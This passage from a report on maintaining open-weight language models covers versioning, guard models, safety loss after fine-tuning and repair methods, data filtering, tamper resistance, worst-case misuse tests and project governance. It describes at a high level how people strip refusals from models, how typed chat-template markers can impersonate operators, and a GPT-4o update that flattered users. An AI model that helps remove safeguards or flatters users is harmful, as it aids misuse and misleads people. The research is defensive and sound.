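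Names that stay the same while the model changes cause more trouble. Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek's service supplied eleven successive models under the name "deepseek-chat". People who run downloaded weights avoid this problem only if they control where the files come from. Ollama, a program for running models at home, used the name qwen3:30b-a3b for the original Qwen3 model, which let users turn thinking on or off. Qwen's developers warned that by August 2025 the same name led to the July version, in which thinking is always on.

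Settings can have the same problem. For V4.1-Flash, "high" reasoning effort means level 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's own service but level 50 in the published code. The vLLM guide recommends using the number instead.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers need a fixed version of a model. It cites an experiment in which scores for recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two closed OpenAI models. OpenAI has since withdrawn some of the versions that researchers tested, so nobody can repeat that work. Open weights let researchers keep a version stable but don't guarantee it, because a developer can replace or delete the files. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to store a copy if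 they can.

Software projects keep old releases available and publish corrected ones beside them. Model developers can do the same, so that a researcher can repeat an experiment with the original, unchanged weights and a business with a faulty model can get new ones. The two V4.1-Flash checkpoints show that this takes little effort.

Semantic versioning would carry over well to the files that accompany the weights. V4.1-Flash-1017 works with the same commands and message format as its predecessor, and a version number could indicate this. Compatible behaviour is much harder to promise. A developer who adopted Raffel's patch releases would first have to say which tasks the model supports.

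Published comparisons between model versions are narrow. The card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* compares the new checkpoint with the July one on five programming tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, the score rose from 65.8 to 69.2. The card doesn't compare how often the two checkpoints refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's change log describes many checkpoints by their scores in mathematics, programming and tool use, but gives no safety score for any of them. Users therefore can't tell from these documents whether a new version has become easier to misuse.

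### Guard models and other safety tools

Safety measures that are separate from the main model are easier to update. An operator can install a better guard model, for example, without retraining the main model, and one guard model can protect many models and their derivatives.

Meta published four numbered versions of its guard model, Llama Guard, between December 2023 and April 2025, each built from a newer Llama model. The second version sorted harmful content into 11 categories and the third into 14, so operators whose software depended on the categories had to adapt it. Updating a guard still takes much less work than repeating a fine-tune.

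OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy together with the content it judges, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy. For instance, a gaming forum could add a rule against selling cheats, and reviewers could discuss the wording as they would a change to a program. OpenAI still controls the official checkpoint, and the model may misapply a clear rule. The model also needs more computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

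OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a non-profit founded in 2025 to provide free safety tools for online services. ROOST also runs a GitHub community where people who use open safety models can share tests and advice. Nvidia lists a larger effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 120 organisations contribute tools and findings to make AI agents more secure. These projects can use the methods of open-source stewardship because much of what they share is code, policies and test cases. The methods also suit evaluation suites, since anyone can propose a test or correct a wrong answer.

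A chat template can be a safety tool. An attacker may type the markers that a model uses to separate speakers, to make part of a message look like an instruction from the operator. The independently maintained gpt-oss template checks for this by default, but an operator can turn the check off.

Most safety tools are optional in the same way. In November 2026, DeepSeek added a safety check to its paid service that reviews the model's inputs and outputs. Customers have to switch it on, and DeepSeek tells those who serve the public to do so. The check runs on DeepSeek's computers, so people who download the weights must find a substitute. Safety tools are therefore among the easiest parts of a model system to maintain, but the people most likely to misuse a model have no reason to install them.

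### Support periods and fault reports

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, provides five years of standard security updates for its long-term releases, so businesses can plan around the end date. The pages for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, Moonshot's K2-Instruct-0905 and Qwen3 give no support period for the weights and no separate channel for reporting unsafe behaviour. DeepSeek invites people to raise an issue or send an e-mail, Moonshot gives a support address, and Qwen directs them to Discord or the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Nvidia's and Meta's model cards do link to forms for reporting security problems and harmful output.

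Users who find a security fault in a program can often look up a public notice naming the affected versions and the one that fixes it. DeepSeek's change log goes back to May 2024 and contains no such notice for weights. Notices would be harder to write for models, because a new checkpoint may make an attack less likely to succeed without stopping it. But a developer could still publish the attack's success rate before and after the update and list the checkpoints it tested. Hugging Face marks files as safe after scanning them for malicious code, but the scan doesn't test the model's behaviour.

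The survey that Mozilla used gives some idea of how this affects users. The research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Overall, 24% found maintenance and updates a challenge, ranging from 18% in Greater China to 31% in South America. Another 22% named a lack of specialised support. SlashData found that 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models, and attributed the gap to the work of running the system. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to name such operational problems, while cost and compliance made little difference.

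One answer option in the survey covers updating servers, replacing a chat template and moving to a new checkpoint, so the 24% doesn't show how many developers wanted the weights repaired. Renting a closed model would spare developers much of this work, but they would have to change models whenever the provider did.

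## Experiments on safety training after a model is modified

Safety training changes the same weights that other people later fine-tune. Popular models have so many derivatives that much of their use may be of versions the developer never tested for safety. Researchers have measured how much of the safety training these versions keep. They have also tried to repair derivatives, and to change models before release to make them harder to misuse.

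### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Many people deliberately remove the safeguards of open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of published language models were fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on harmless instructions and answers, and it then complied with harmful requests more often. Seth and colleagues credit them with showing this first, and cite later studies that found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

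Seth and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects refusals with SafeTune, their software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. They took four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and fine-tuned copies on harmless data covering mathematics, code, medicine, law or general instructions. They scored each copy by its average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 copies refused less often than the models they were copied from.

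Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered them by between 26 and 44. Training on code lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by only 0.3 points but cut Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. A company therefore can't tell from the subject of its training data whether a fine-tuned model is safe. A single test may also mislead it. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on medical data, refused 79.5% of the requests in one test set and 22.1% in another.

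General safety tests can also miss the harm that matters most to a particular business. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it refused none of the prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, and 95.8% of its responses to those prompts justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. The original model had also done poorly, refusing 8.3% of these prompts and giving such justifications in 66.7% of responses. The original developer's safety training had never covered this problem well, so preserving that training perfectly would not have been enough.

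### Public derivatives of Llama and Qwen

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that other people had published, whereas Seth and colleagues made their own. They picked four models on Hugging Face that had 1 billion to 2 billion weights and that many people had built on. These had about 2,700 derivatives, which a keyword filter reduced to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each derivative's description covered its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the best descriptions and chose a varied group of derivatives.

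They kept two families for full testing, eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each version with the developer's own safety-trained model. The sample leans towards well-documented derivatives and includes some whose makers had deliberately weakened the models' refusals, so the averages don't show what happens to a typical derivative.

The researchers used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts, arranged in four groups. The first two groups measure whether a model refuses harmful requests in general and requests for help with cyberattacks. The third measures whether it answers harmless requests that merely sound suspicious, and the fourth covers knowledge and reasoning. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For harmful requests,

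score = 100 × (1 − share of harmful requests the model complied with)

About 60% of the prompts went into building a repair, and the researchers scored the models on the rest.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses cyberattack help | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety-trained by Meta | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
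| Its eight other versions | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same eight, repaired | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, safety-trained by Alibaba | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Its four derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| The same four, repaired | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

The Llama versions lost 4.9 points on harmful requests, while the Qwen derivatives lost none on average. The Qwen derivatives' main fault was that they refused far more harmless requests than Alibaba's model did. Both families also lost more than 9 points in knowledge and reasoning.

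Even the Llama loss is smaller than it looks, because one of the eight versions is Meta's model from before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it had no such safety training to lose. Excluding that version, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1 on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyberattack requests. Individual derivatives varied widely around these averages. One Llama derivative, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points on harmful requests and 29.9 on cyberattack requests, while another, Vikhr-Instruct, became 6.2 points safer.

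The measurements are also noisy. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of the items. Using only one judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. A Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below Meta's version on harmful requests, which suggests that the tests did not separate safe from unsafe small models well. The results are good evidence that derivatives vary and need testing, but they only weakly indicate how much safety derivatives usually lose.

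### One repair for a family of derivatives

Han and Takahashi's repair is a small weight change, stored as an adapter. They calculate it once from the developer's safety-trained model by comparing the model's internal values on harmful and harmless prompts. An operator can add the adapter to any derivative of that model. The calculation takes one or two minutes on a single older Nvidia chip and doesn't require the derivative's training data. Of the methods in these experiments, this comes closest to a security patch that one party can prepare for a whole family of models.

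The adapter raised the Llama versions' score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, putting it above the score of Meta's own model. Across all four groups of tests, it recovered 55% of the average loss in the Llama family and 36% in the Qwen family. But three Llama derivatives got worse overall, including Vikhr-Instruct, which hadn't lost any safety before the adapter was applied.

On these small models, the repair lowered scores for answering harmless requests by about 2 points and did not lower scores for knowledge and reasoning. The knowledge and reasoning result is weak evidence, because Meta's model scored only 16.9 on those tests and the derivatives scored even lower, which left little room for a drop. The losses were clearer on larger models. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 points on harmful requests but lost 7.6 on harmless ones and 2.5 in knowledge and reasoning, so their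 overall average fell slightly. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.3 points on harmful requests and lost 4.4 on harmless ones.

Han and Takahashi also tried two earlier repair methods on the same Llama versions. SafetyLock, which alters a model's internal values as it runs, raised scores by 5.8 points on harmful requests but lowered them by 13.8 on harmless ones. RESTA, which adds a safety difference to the weights, raised scores by 5.9 points on harmful requests and 1.6 on harmless ones, matching the new adapter's overall improvement.

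The researchers did not test the adapter against attackers who tailor their prompts to it or alter the weights. They warn that others could misuse such adapters to weaken refusals, and they plan to release theirs in stages. The adapter is optional, like other separate safety tools.

### Repairs compared in SafeTune

Seth and colleagues sort more than thirty repair methods into four families. The first patches the weights after fine-tuning, using the weight arithmetic used in model merging. The second repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects refusals. The third, unlearning, trains the finished model further to stop it producing harmful content. The fourth, steering, changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of repaired checkpoints. The table gives average refusal rates for one method from each of the other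 three families.

| Fine-tuned model | Before repair | Weight patch | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

A weight patch takes seconds and worked best on models that had lost little safety, while the slower methods did better on models that had lost more. Many of the repaired models refused more often than the originals, which had average refusal rates of 80.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 78.1% for the smaller one. A higher rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that refused every request would score 100%, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of safety. Their results also come from single runs.

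Constrained fine-tuning is harder than it may sound, because protecting the weights that seem responsible for refusals isn't enough. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, explain why by looking at one layer of a model. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by its weights W. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the product changes by

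WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

Even if ΔW is zero, the first term remains, because changes in earlier layers can alter the input. Peng and colleagues therefore limit how much both the weights and the internal values can change. In tests on four models, this produced the fewest harmful answers of the methods they compared, with little loss of accuracy. Seth and colleagues found that seven other methods of this kind barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families.

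Trying to repair a modified model's safety training can also make the model less safe and less useful. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which cut its refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. A carefully adjusted weight patch raised the rate to 72.0% in about four seconds and left the model's medical knowledge intact. In a separate run, a similar patch at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score from about 50% to 20.7%. Anyone who applies a repair therefore needs to test both safety and usefulness, and to know what the modified model is for.

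This usually means the derivative's maker has to do the work. The original developer could publish the reference models needed for a weight patch, but it can't repeat someone else's fine-tuning without their data. A software maintainer can usually fix a library without needing anything from the downstream users who depend on it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another, they ran a small classifier on the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and kept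 those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology related to such weapons. They adapted an existing multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on it. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that hid the alternative answers, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

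The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences had. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a defence the researchers had added after training. The second result matters most for derivatives, because it means a developer's work can survive changes by people who don't know about it.

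The protection has limits. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, so they showed resistance only to attacks that a small company could afford. The test also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

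Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data works best when developers can remove a whole scientific field, and that it does little to change tendencies such as producing offensive text. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the limits before publishing the weights, amid growing fears of attacks by autonomous AI. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data and that the company says it reduced the model's hacking skills. That claim applies to the model as released, and further training by someone else could restore some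 of those skills.

OpenAI had little success with a milder approach for gpt-oss, which was to roughly halve the amount of training text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

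Filtering also has to happen before training. If a developer discovered after release that the filter had missed something, they would have to train a new model, and the released one would retain what it learned from the missed data.

### Training models to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In one approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. If this worked well, a developer could release a capable model and still limit what others could turn it into.

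So far, such defences have not held up well. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who propose them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about unlearning, which recent studies reversed with fewer than 100 examples.

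Counting training steps can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A modest obstacle could still deter someone who is just curious and protect against accidental loss. It would do little against a determined group with money, the case that worries developers most. Casper and colleagues think that longer training, or adding the defence during pre-training, might work better, but they allow that knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply once a model has learned it.

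### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer that can't prevent harmful modification can still test how dangerous a modified model would be. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities, so they didn't rely on refusals for protection. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

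They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

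OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers did not give those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

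The tests can't set a firm upper limit on what a modified model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, that their attacking software was simple, and that restoring the omitted biology documents to the training data might have helped. In hacking, the model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Models have improved greatly at such work since 2025, so the same test on a newer model could end differently. Attackers can also apply future methods to gpt-oss, because its weights will still be available.

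Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also let the total risk grow large, because each release may add too little to look dangerous on its own. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Despite these limits, the tests gave OpenAI information that refusal scores could not, at the last point when it could still decide not to publish the model. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

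### How a fix spreads

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made picture can cause a popular image library to run an attacker's code, and tells the maintainers privately. A maintainer traces the fault to a few lines, corrects them, and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The project publishes a new version, with a notice listing the affected ones, and Linux distributors package it. Programs that share the computer's copy of the library then use the corrected code the next time they start, without any changes by their programmers, though programs that include a private copy need a separate update.

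A researcher may find a way of phrasing dangerous requests that an open-weight model fails to refuse. Such flaws are at least as easy to find as software bugs, because anyone can run and study the model. They are harder to fix because there is no faulty line of code to look for. The developer instead trains the model on examples of the problem, then checks whether other phrasings still get past the model and whether the training has harmed anything else. It can then easily publish the new checkpoint.

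The comparison with open-source software fails when derivatives need to adopt an update. An operator running the original model can switch to the new checkpoint, but a fully fine-tuned derivative has no shared part that the developer could replace. Its maker has to repeat the fine-tuning or repair the old derivative, then test the result. Derivatives published as separate adapters are easier to move to the new checkpoint, but they still need testing because they were trained on the old weights.

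The developer may not know whom to tell. Many people who release derivatives name the base model, but some don't, and private derivatives never appear on a public site. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights. These could help developers find public derivatives that need a fix, but developers still couldn't change the derivatives they found.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer roll the model back for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version. It could not have done that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare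 and colleagues (2026), a company that hosts a closed model can apply a fix for all users, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

### Unpatched software and unwanted fixes

One possible reply is that software users often don't install fixes either. Servers, routers and hospital machines can run for years with known faults, and anyone can still get old versions of open-source programs. Linux maintainers can't force companies to update. On this view, open-weight models have an ordinary maintenance problem, though perhaps a more expensive one.

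The reply is right about faults that hurt the people running the model. If a model recommends wrong doses of medicine or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, its operator has good reason to install a better version. For these faults, the remaining difference from open-source software is mainly the work of updating derivatives, which might be reduced by repairs that can be applied from one derivative to another.

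The comparison with open-source software is much weaker for deliberate misuse. Each person who updates a faulty image library is one fewer target for an attacker, even if the attacker keeps an old copy. But an attacker who keeps old model weights can still use all of the model's capabilities, however many other people switch to the safer version. The people whose behaviour the fix is meant to prevent also have the most reason to refuse it. In this respect, an open-weight model resembles a published hacking tool more than a faulty library, because the tool's author can't make it harmless by releasing a weaker version.

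Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier for casual users, but removal doesn't reach copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. Developers therefore have to do most of their work against misuse before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest giving access in stages, so that a developer can monitor use and change the safeguards or cancel the release while it still controls every copy.

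After a model is released, other people can still protect what an attacker might target. If a model helps someone find a flaw in a web server, the server's maintainers can fix it, and everyone who installs the fix is safe from that attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Biological threats have no such quick fix. Wallace and colleagues call for wider investment in defences against both cyberattacks and biological threats.

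## Interviews and case reports on who controls shared projects

Developers have to do most of their work to prevent misuse before they publish a model, so it matters who can influence decisions during training. Interviews with developers and accounts of a few large joint projects are better evidence of this than public commits and comments, which show little about it.

### Interviews at fourteen projects

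Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had published language models. The interviewees came from companies such as Meta and Ant Group, research institutes such as Ai2 and AI Singapore, and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. The researchers asked where and why people from different organisations worked together, and who made the decisions.

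The choice of projects probably makes model development look more collaborative than it usually is. The researchers began with 250 heavily downloaded language models on Hugging Face, noticed that community-run projects were missing, and added several they already knew. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from these added projects. The sample includes no one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba's Qwen team, and it leaves out projects that failed. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another. The study is good evidence of which arrangements exist, but not of how common they are.

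The researchers sorted the projects into five organisational models.

| Organisational model | Examples | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's own staff and contractors |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, though funders and partners have influence |
| Several research organisations | OpenGPT-X in Germany | The partners, under a joint agreement |
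| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia, the Polish model Bielik | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it |
| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, but the company can settle a question |

The categories overlap a little. The study places Aya, a multilingual model from the non-profit arm of the Canadian company Cohere, with the non-profit projects in one passage and with the company-backed ones in another. But in four of the five categories, a single organisation can make the final decision. The exception is projects like OpenGPT-X, where several organisations share that power by contract.

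The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS led OpenGPT-X, which had ten German partners, including universities, companies and research centres. The grant agreement fixed each partner's job in advance. The technical university in Dresden, for example, evaluated the model. This is a workable way to share control, but it leaves little room for newcomers. An interviewee at Ai2 explained that partners have to settle the scope of a collaboration before work starts, because the scope affects which experiments the team will run. AI Singapore requires a contract for most outside contributions. A programmer can send in a patch to Linux at any time, but someone with a good idea halfway through a training run will usually have to wait for the next model.

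### Company-led models and single-vendor software

Some open-source programs belong to one company, which employs most of the developers and decides which changes to accept. Linåker and colleagues compare models such as Llama to this single-vendor software. The company's staff choose the model's design and have the final say, and the company uses the model in its own products. Outsiders use the finished model and can ask for changes, but the company chooses whether to respond. It may also use the licence to limit what users do with derivatives.

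Outsiders can choose what to fine-tune their own copies of the model for, which languages to add and whether to publish the result. They don't decide what goes into the training data, how the developer tests the model, when it is ready for release or whether it will have a successor.

The comparison is sound as far as authority goes, but a user of single-vendor software has the source code, so they can offer the company a finished repair and maintain their own version if it refuses. A Llama user can't make an equivalent offer and has to influence the company in other ways.

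Research by two outsiders, Land and Bartolo, changed how Ai2 trained later models, though they contributed no weights or code to them. They studied "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced many of these failures to fragments the model had rarely seen in training. An Ai2 interviewee said the finding led the institute to work on vocabulary and training stability, which improved its own models. The interviewee also said that researchers can check this kind of explanation much more easily when a developer has published the training data.

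Personal access is another form of influence. Hugging Face gave an unfinished version of SmolLM to several start-ups, asked what was missing, and used their answers before releasing the final model. AI Singapore talked to Meta's Llama team on private chat channels and received early access to models. It worked more closely with Google, and the two built the fourth version of SEA-LION together. These partners had more influence than ordinary users, but only because the developer had invited them. The outside engineers who met Meta's PyTorch team every two weeks were in a similar position, except that they could also submit code.

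Non-profits also keep central control of shared projects, including ordinary software. EleutherAI is a non-profit that welcomes volunteers, but its core team has the final say over its training library and its evaluation program, the LM Evaluation Harness. The team's interviewee said that thousands of people use the harness in production, so an inconsistent change could break their work. EleutherAI lets volunteers start and lead less critical projects on its Discord server. Copying and modifying the harness takes little computing power, so computing costs can't be why the team keeps control of it. Unlike someone who has only a model's weights, a dissatisfied user of the harness can leave with everything needed to continue developing it.

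### Six areas of collaboration

Linåker and colleagues found that people worked together in six areas, of which the model itself was only one.

| Area | Example of outside involvement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Start-ups tested an unfinished SmolLM | Secrecy and scarce expertise |
| Data | More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, which aimed to cover 101 languages | Copyright and the cost of preparing data |
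| Software | Norway's National Library worked with Hugging Face to convert training code to another framework | Tools built around one organisation's systems |
| Evaluation | Speakers of less widely used languages helped write tests | None identified |
| Computing power | A Polish supercomputing centre provided the machines to train Bielik | Dependence on whoever owns the chips |
| Documentation and community work | Masakhane's members taught students to train models | Volunteers leave when their jobs or lives change |

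The researchers explain these differences partly by how much expertise a task needs and who controls the materials. They also consider modularity, or how far people can work on one part without affecting the rest. A volunteer can add a Javanese reading test to an evaluation suite without changing any other test. But a new collection of Javanese text has to pass the developer's filters, compete for space with other training data and be used in a training run that affects every language the model handles.

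Bielik shows how one project can be open in some areas and closed in others. The foundation behind it, SpeakLeash, has about 100 active members on Discord and another 3,500 who mostly watch. Its community built data-collection tools and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic language, but the founders made the important training decisions. An interviewee said that few people in Poland had the expertise to train such a model, and that involving 300 people in the training would be "very unoptimized".

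Collaboration also changed over a model's life. Before and during pre-training, developers worked mainly with selected partners who could supply data, expertise or chips. Post-training was even more closed, apart from shared tests and datasets. The Ai2 interviewee said the field treats its training methods as "a very closely guarded secret". After release, many more people joined in. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a post-training dataset, outside developers used it in more than 130 models within three months.

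Linåker and colleagues describe this shift using the programmer Eric Raymond's terms "cathedral", where a small group builds in private and shows the finished work, and "bazaar", where a crowd builds in public. A software project tends to follow one approach throughout, but a typical open-weight model begins as a cathedral and becomes a bazaar on release. By then, the developer has already made most of the decisions that shape the base model.

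The interviewees said very little about safety, which the researchers call striking given how capable open models have become. The interviews weren't mainly about safety, so this doesn't prove that the teams neglected it. But the study therefore contains no example of outsiders sharing a decision about whether a model was safe to publish.

### PyTorch and the Agentic AI Foundation

Companies have handed over software that models depend on. When Meta transferred PyTorch in September 2022, the Linux Foundation became the project's legal home and set up the PyTorch Foundation to support it. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each had a seat on its first governing board. The board manages money, events and the use of the name, but it doesn't vote on code. Maintainers decide technical questions, and a lead maintainer can settle disputes. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals,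 so no company has a reserved seat among them.

At the time of the transfer, most of PyTorch's senior maintainers worked for Meta. The company gave up sole control of the project's business affairs but kept much of its practical influence for as long as it employed them. This made the transfer safer for users, because the people who understood the code stayed in charge of it.

The PyTorch Foundation has since accepted other programs, including vLLM and Microsoft's training tool DeepSpeed in 2025. Meta shared control of the software it used to train its models, but it never gave the foundation its Llama models.

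The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 on similar lines. Three companies supplied its first projects:

- Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to use outside tools and data.
- Block, a payments company, gave goose, a program for running AI agents.
- OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions that programmers leave for coding agents.

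The foundation's governing board decides how to spend its money and which projects to admit. Each project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction, so paying for membership doesn't give a company a vote on the next version of the protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models, which are the most expensive part of an agent to make and the part they sell.

Giving away a protocol makes commercial sense because it becomes more useful to its inventor as more companies adopt it, and competitors are readier to adopt one that a rival can't change at will. A company that sells access to its best model has reason to keep that model to itself. Nvidia is a more promising candidate for sharing control of a model, because it gains whenever more people train and run models on its chips.

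### BLOOM and the Nemotron Coalition

Two projects have tried to involve many organisations in building a single large model. BigScience, the workshop that produced BLOOM, relied mainly on volunteers, while Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition relies on companies.

| | BLOOM | Nemotron Coalition's first model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 1,000 people from over 250 organisations | Eight companies at launch, besides Nvidia |
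| Computing power | A French public supercomputer | Nvidia's cloud |
| Final say | Hugging Face | No shared procedure announced |
| Result | Weights published in 2022 | First Nemotron 4 model due in early 2027 |

BigScience's organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then opened the project to anyone. Contributors came from 66 countries and joined working groups on subjects such as data, hardware and the choice of the model's basic design. The organisers tried to find people outside their own contacts, particularly in regions such as South America.

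Far fewer people controlled the project than took part in it. According to Linåker and colleagues, Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working on the project full-time, and most of the company's staff took part in the working groups. Its chief scientific officer could make the final decision. Hugging Face's authority came from coordinating the work, providing full-time staff and being the only organisation in contact with the supercomputer's administrators, rather than from paying for the supercomputer, which the French state owned.

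An interviewee from EleutherAI thought that BigScience had still relied too much on committees. The interviewee said that reaching a decision that could guide dozens of people took a long time and produced compromise more than agreement. This is one person's judgement, from an organisation that prefers a small core team. But the warning is fair for training runs, where a delay can leave expensive chips idle and a compromise between two designs may be worse than either.

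The BigScience workshop was temporary, but it had lasting effects. Contributors took its code and methods to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it learned to improve its own software libraries. These benefits didn't depend on anyone maintaining BLOOM. But the workshop left no permanent body with a budget and a supercomputer to train the next version.

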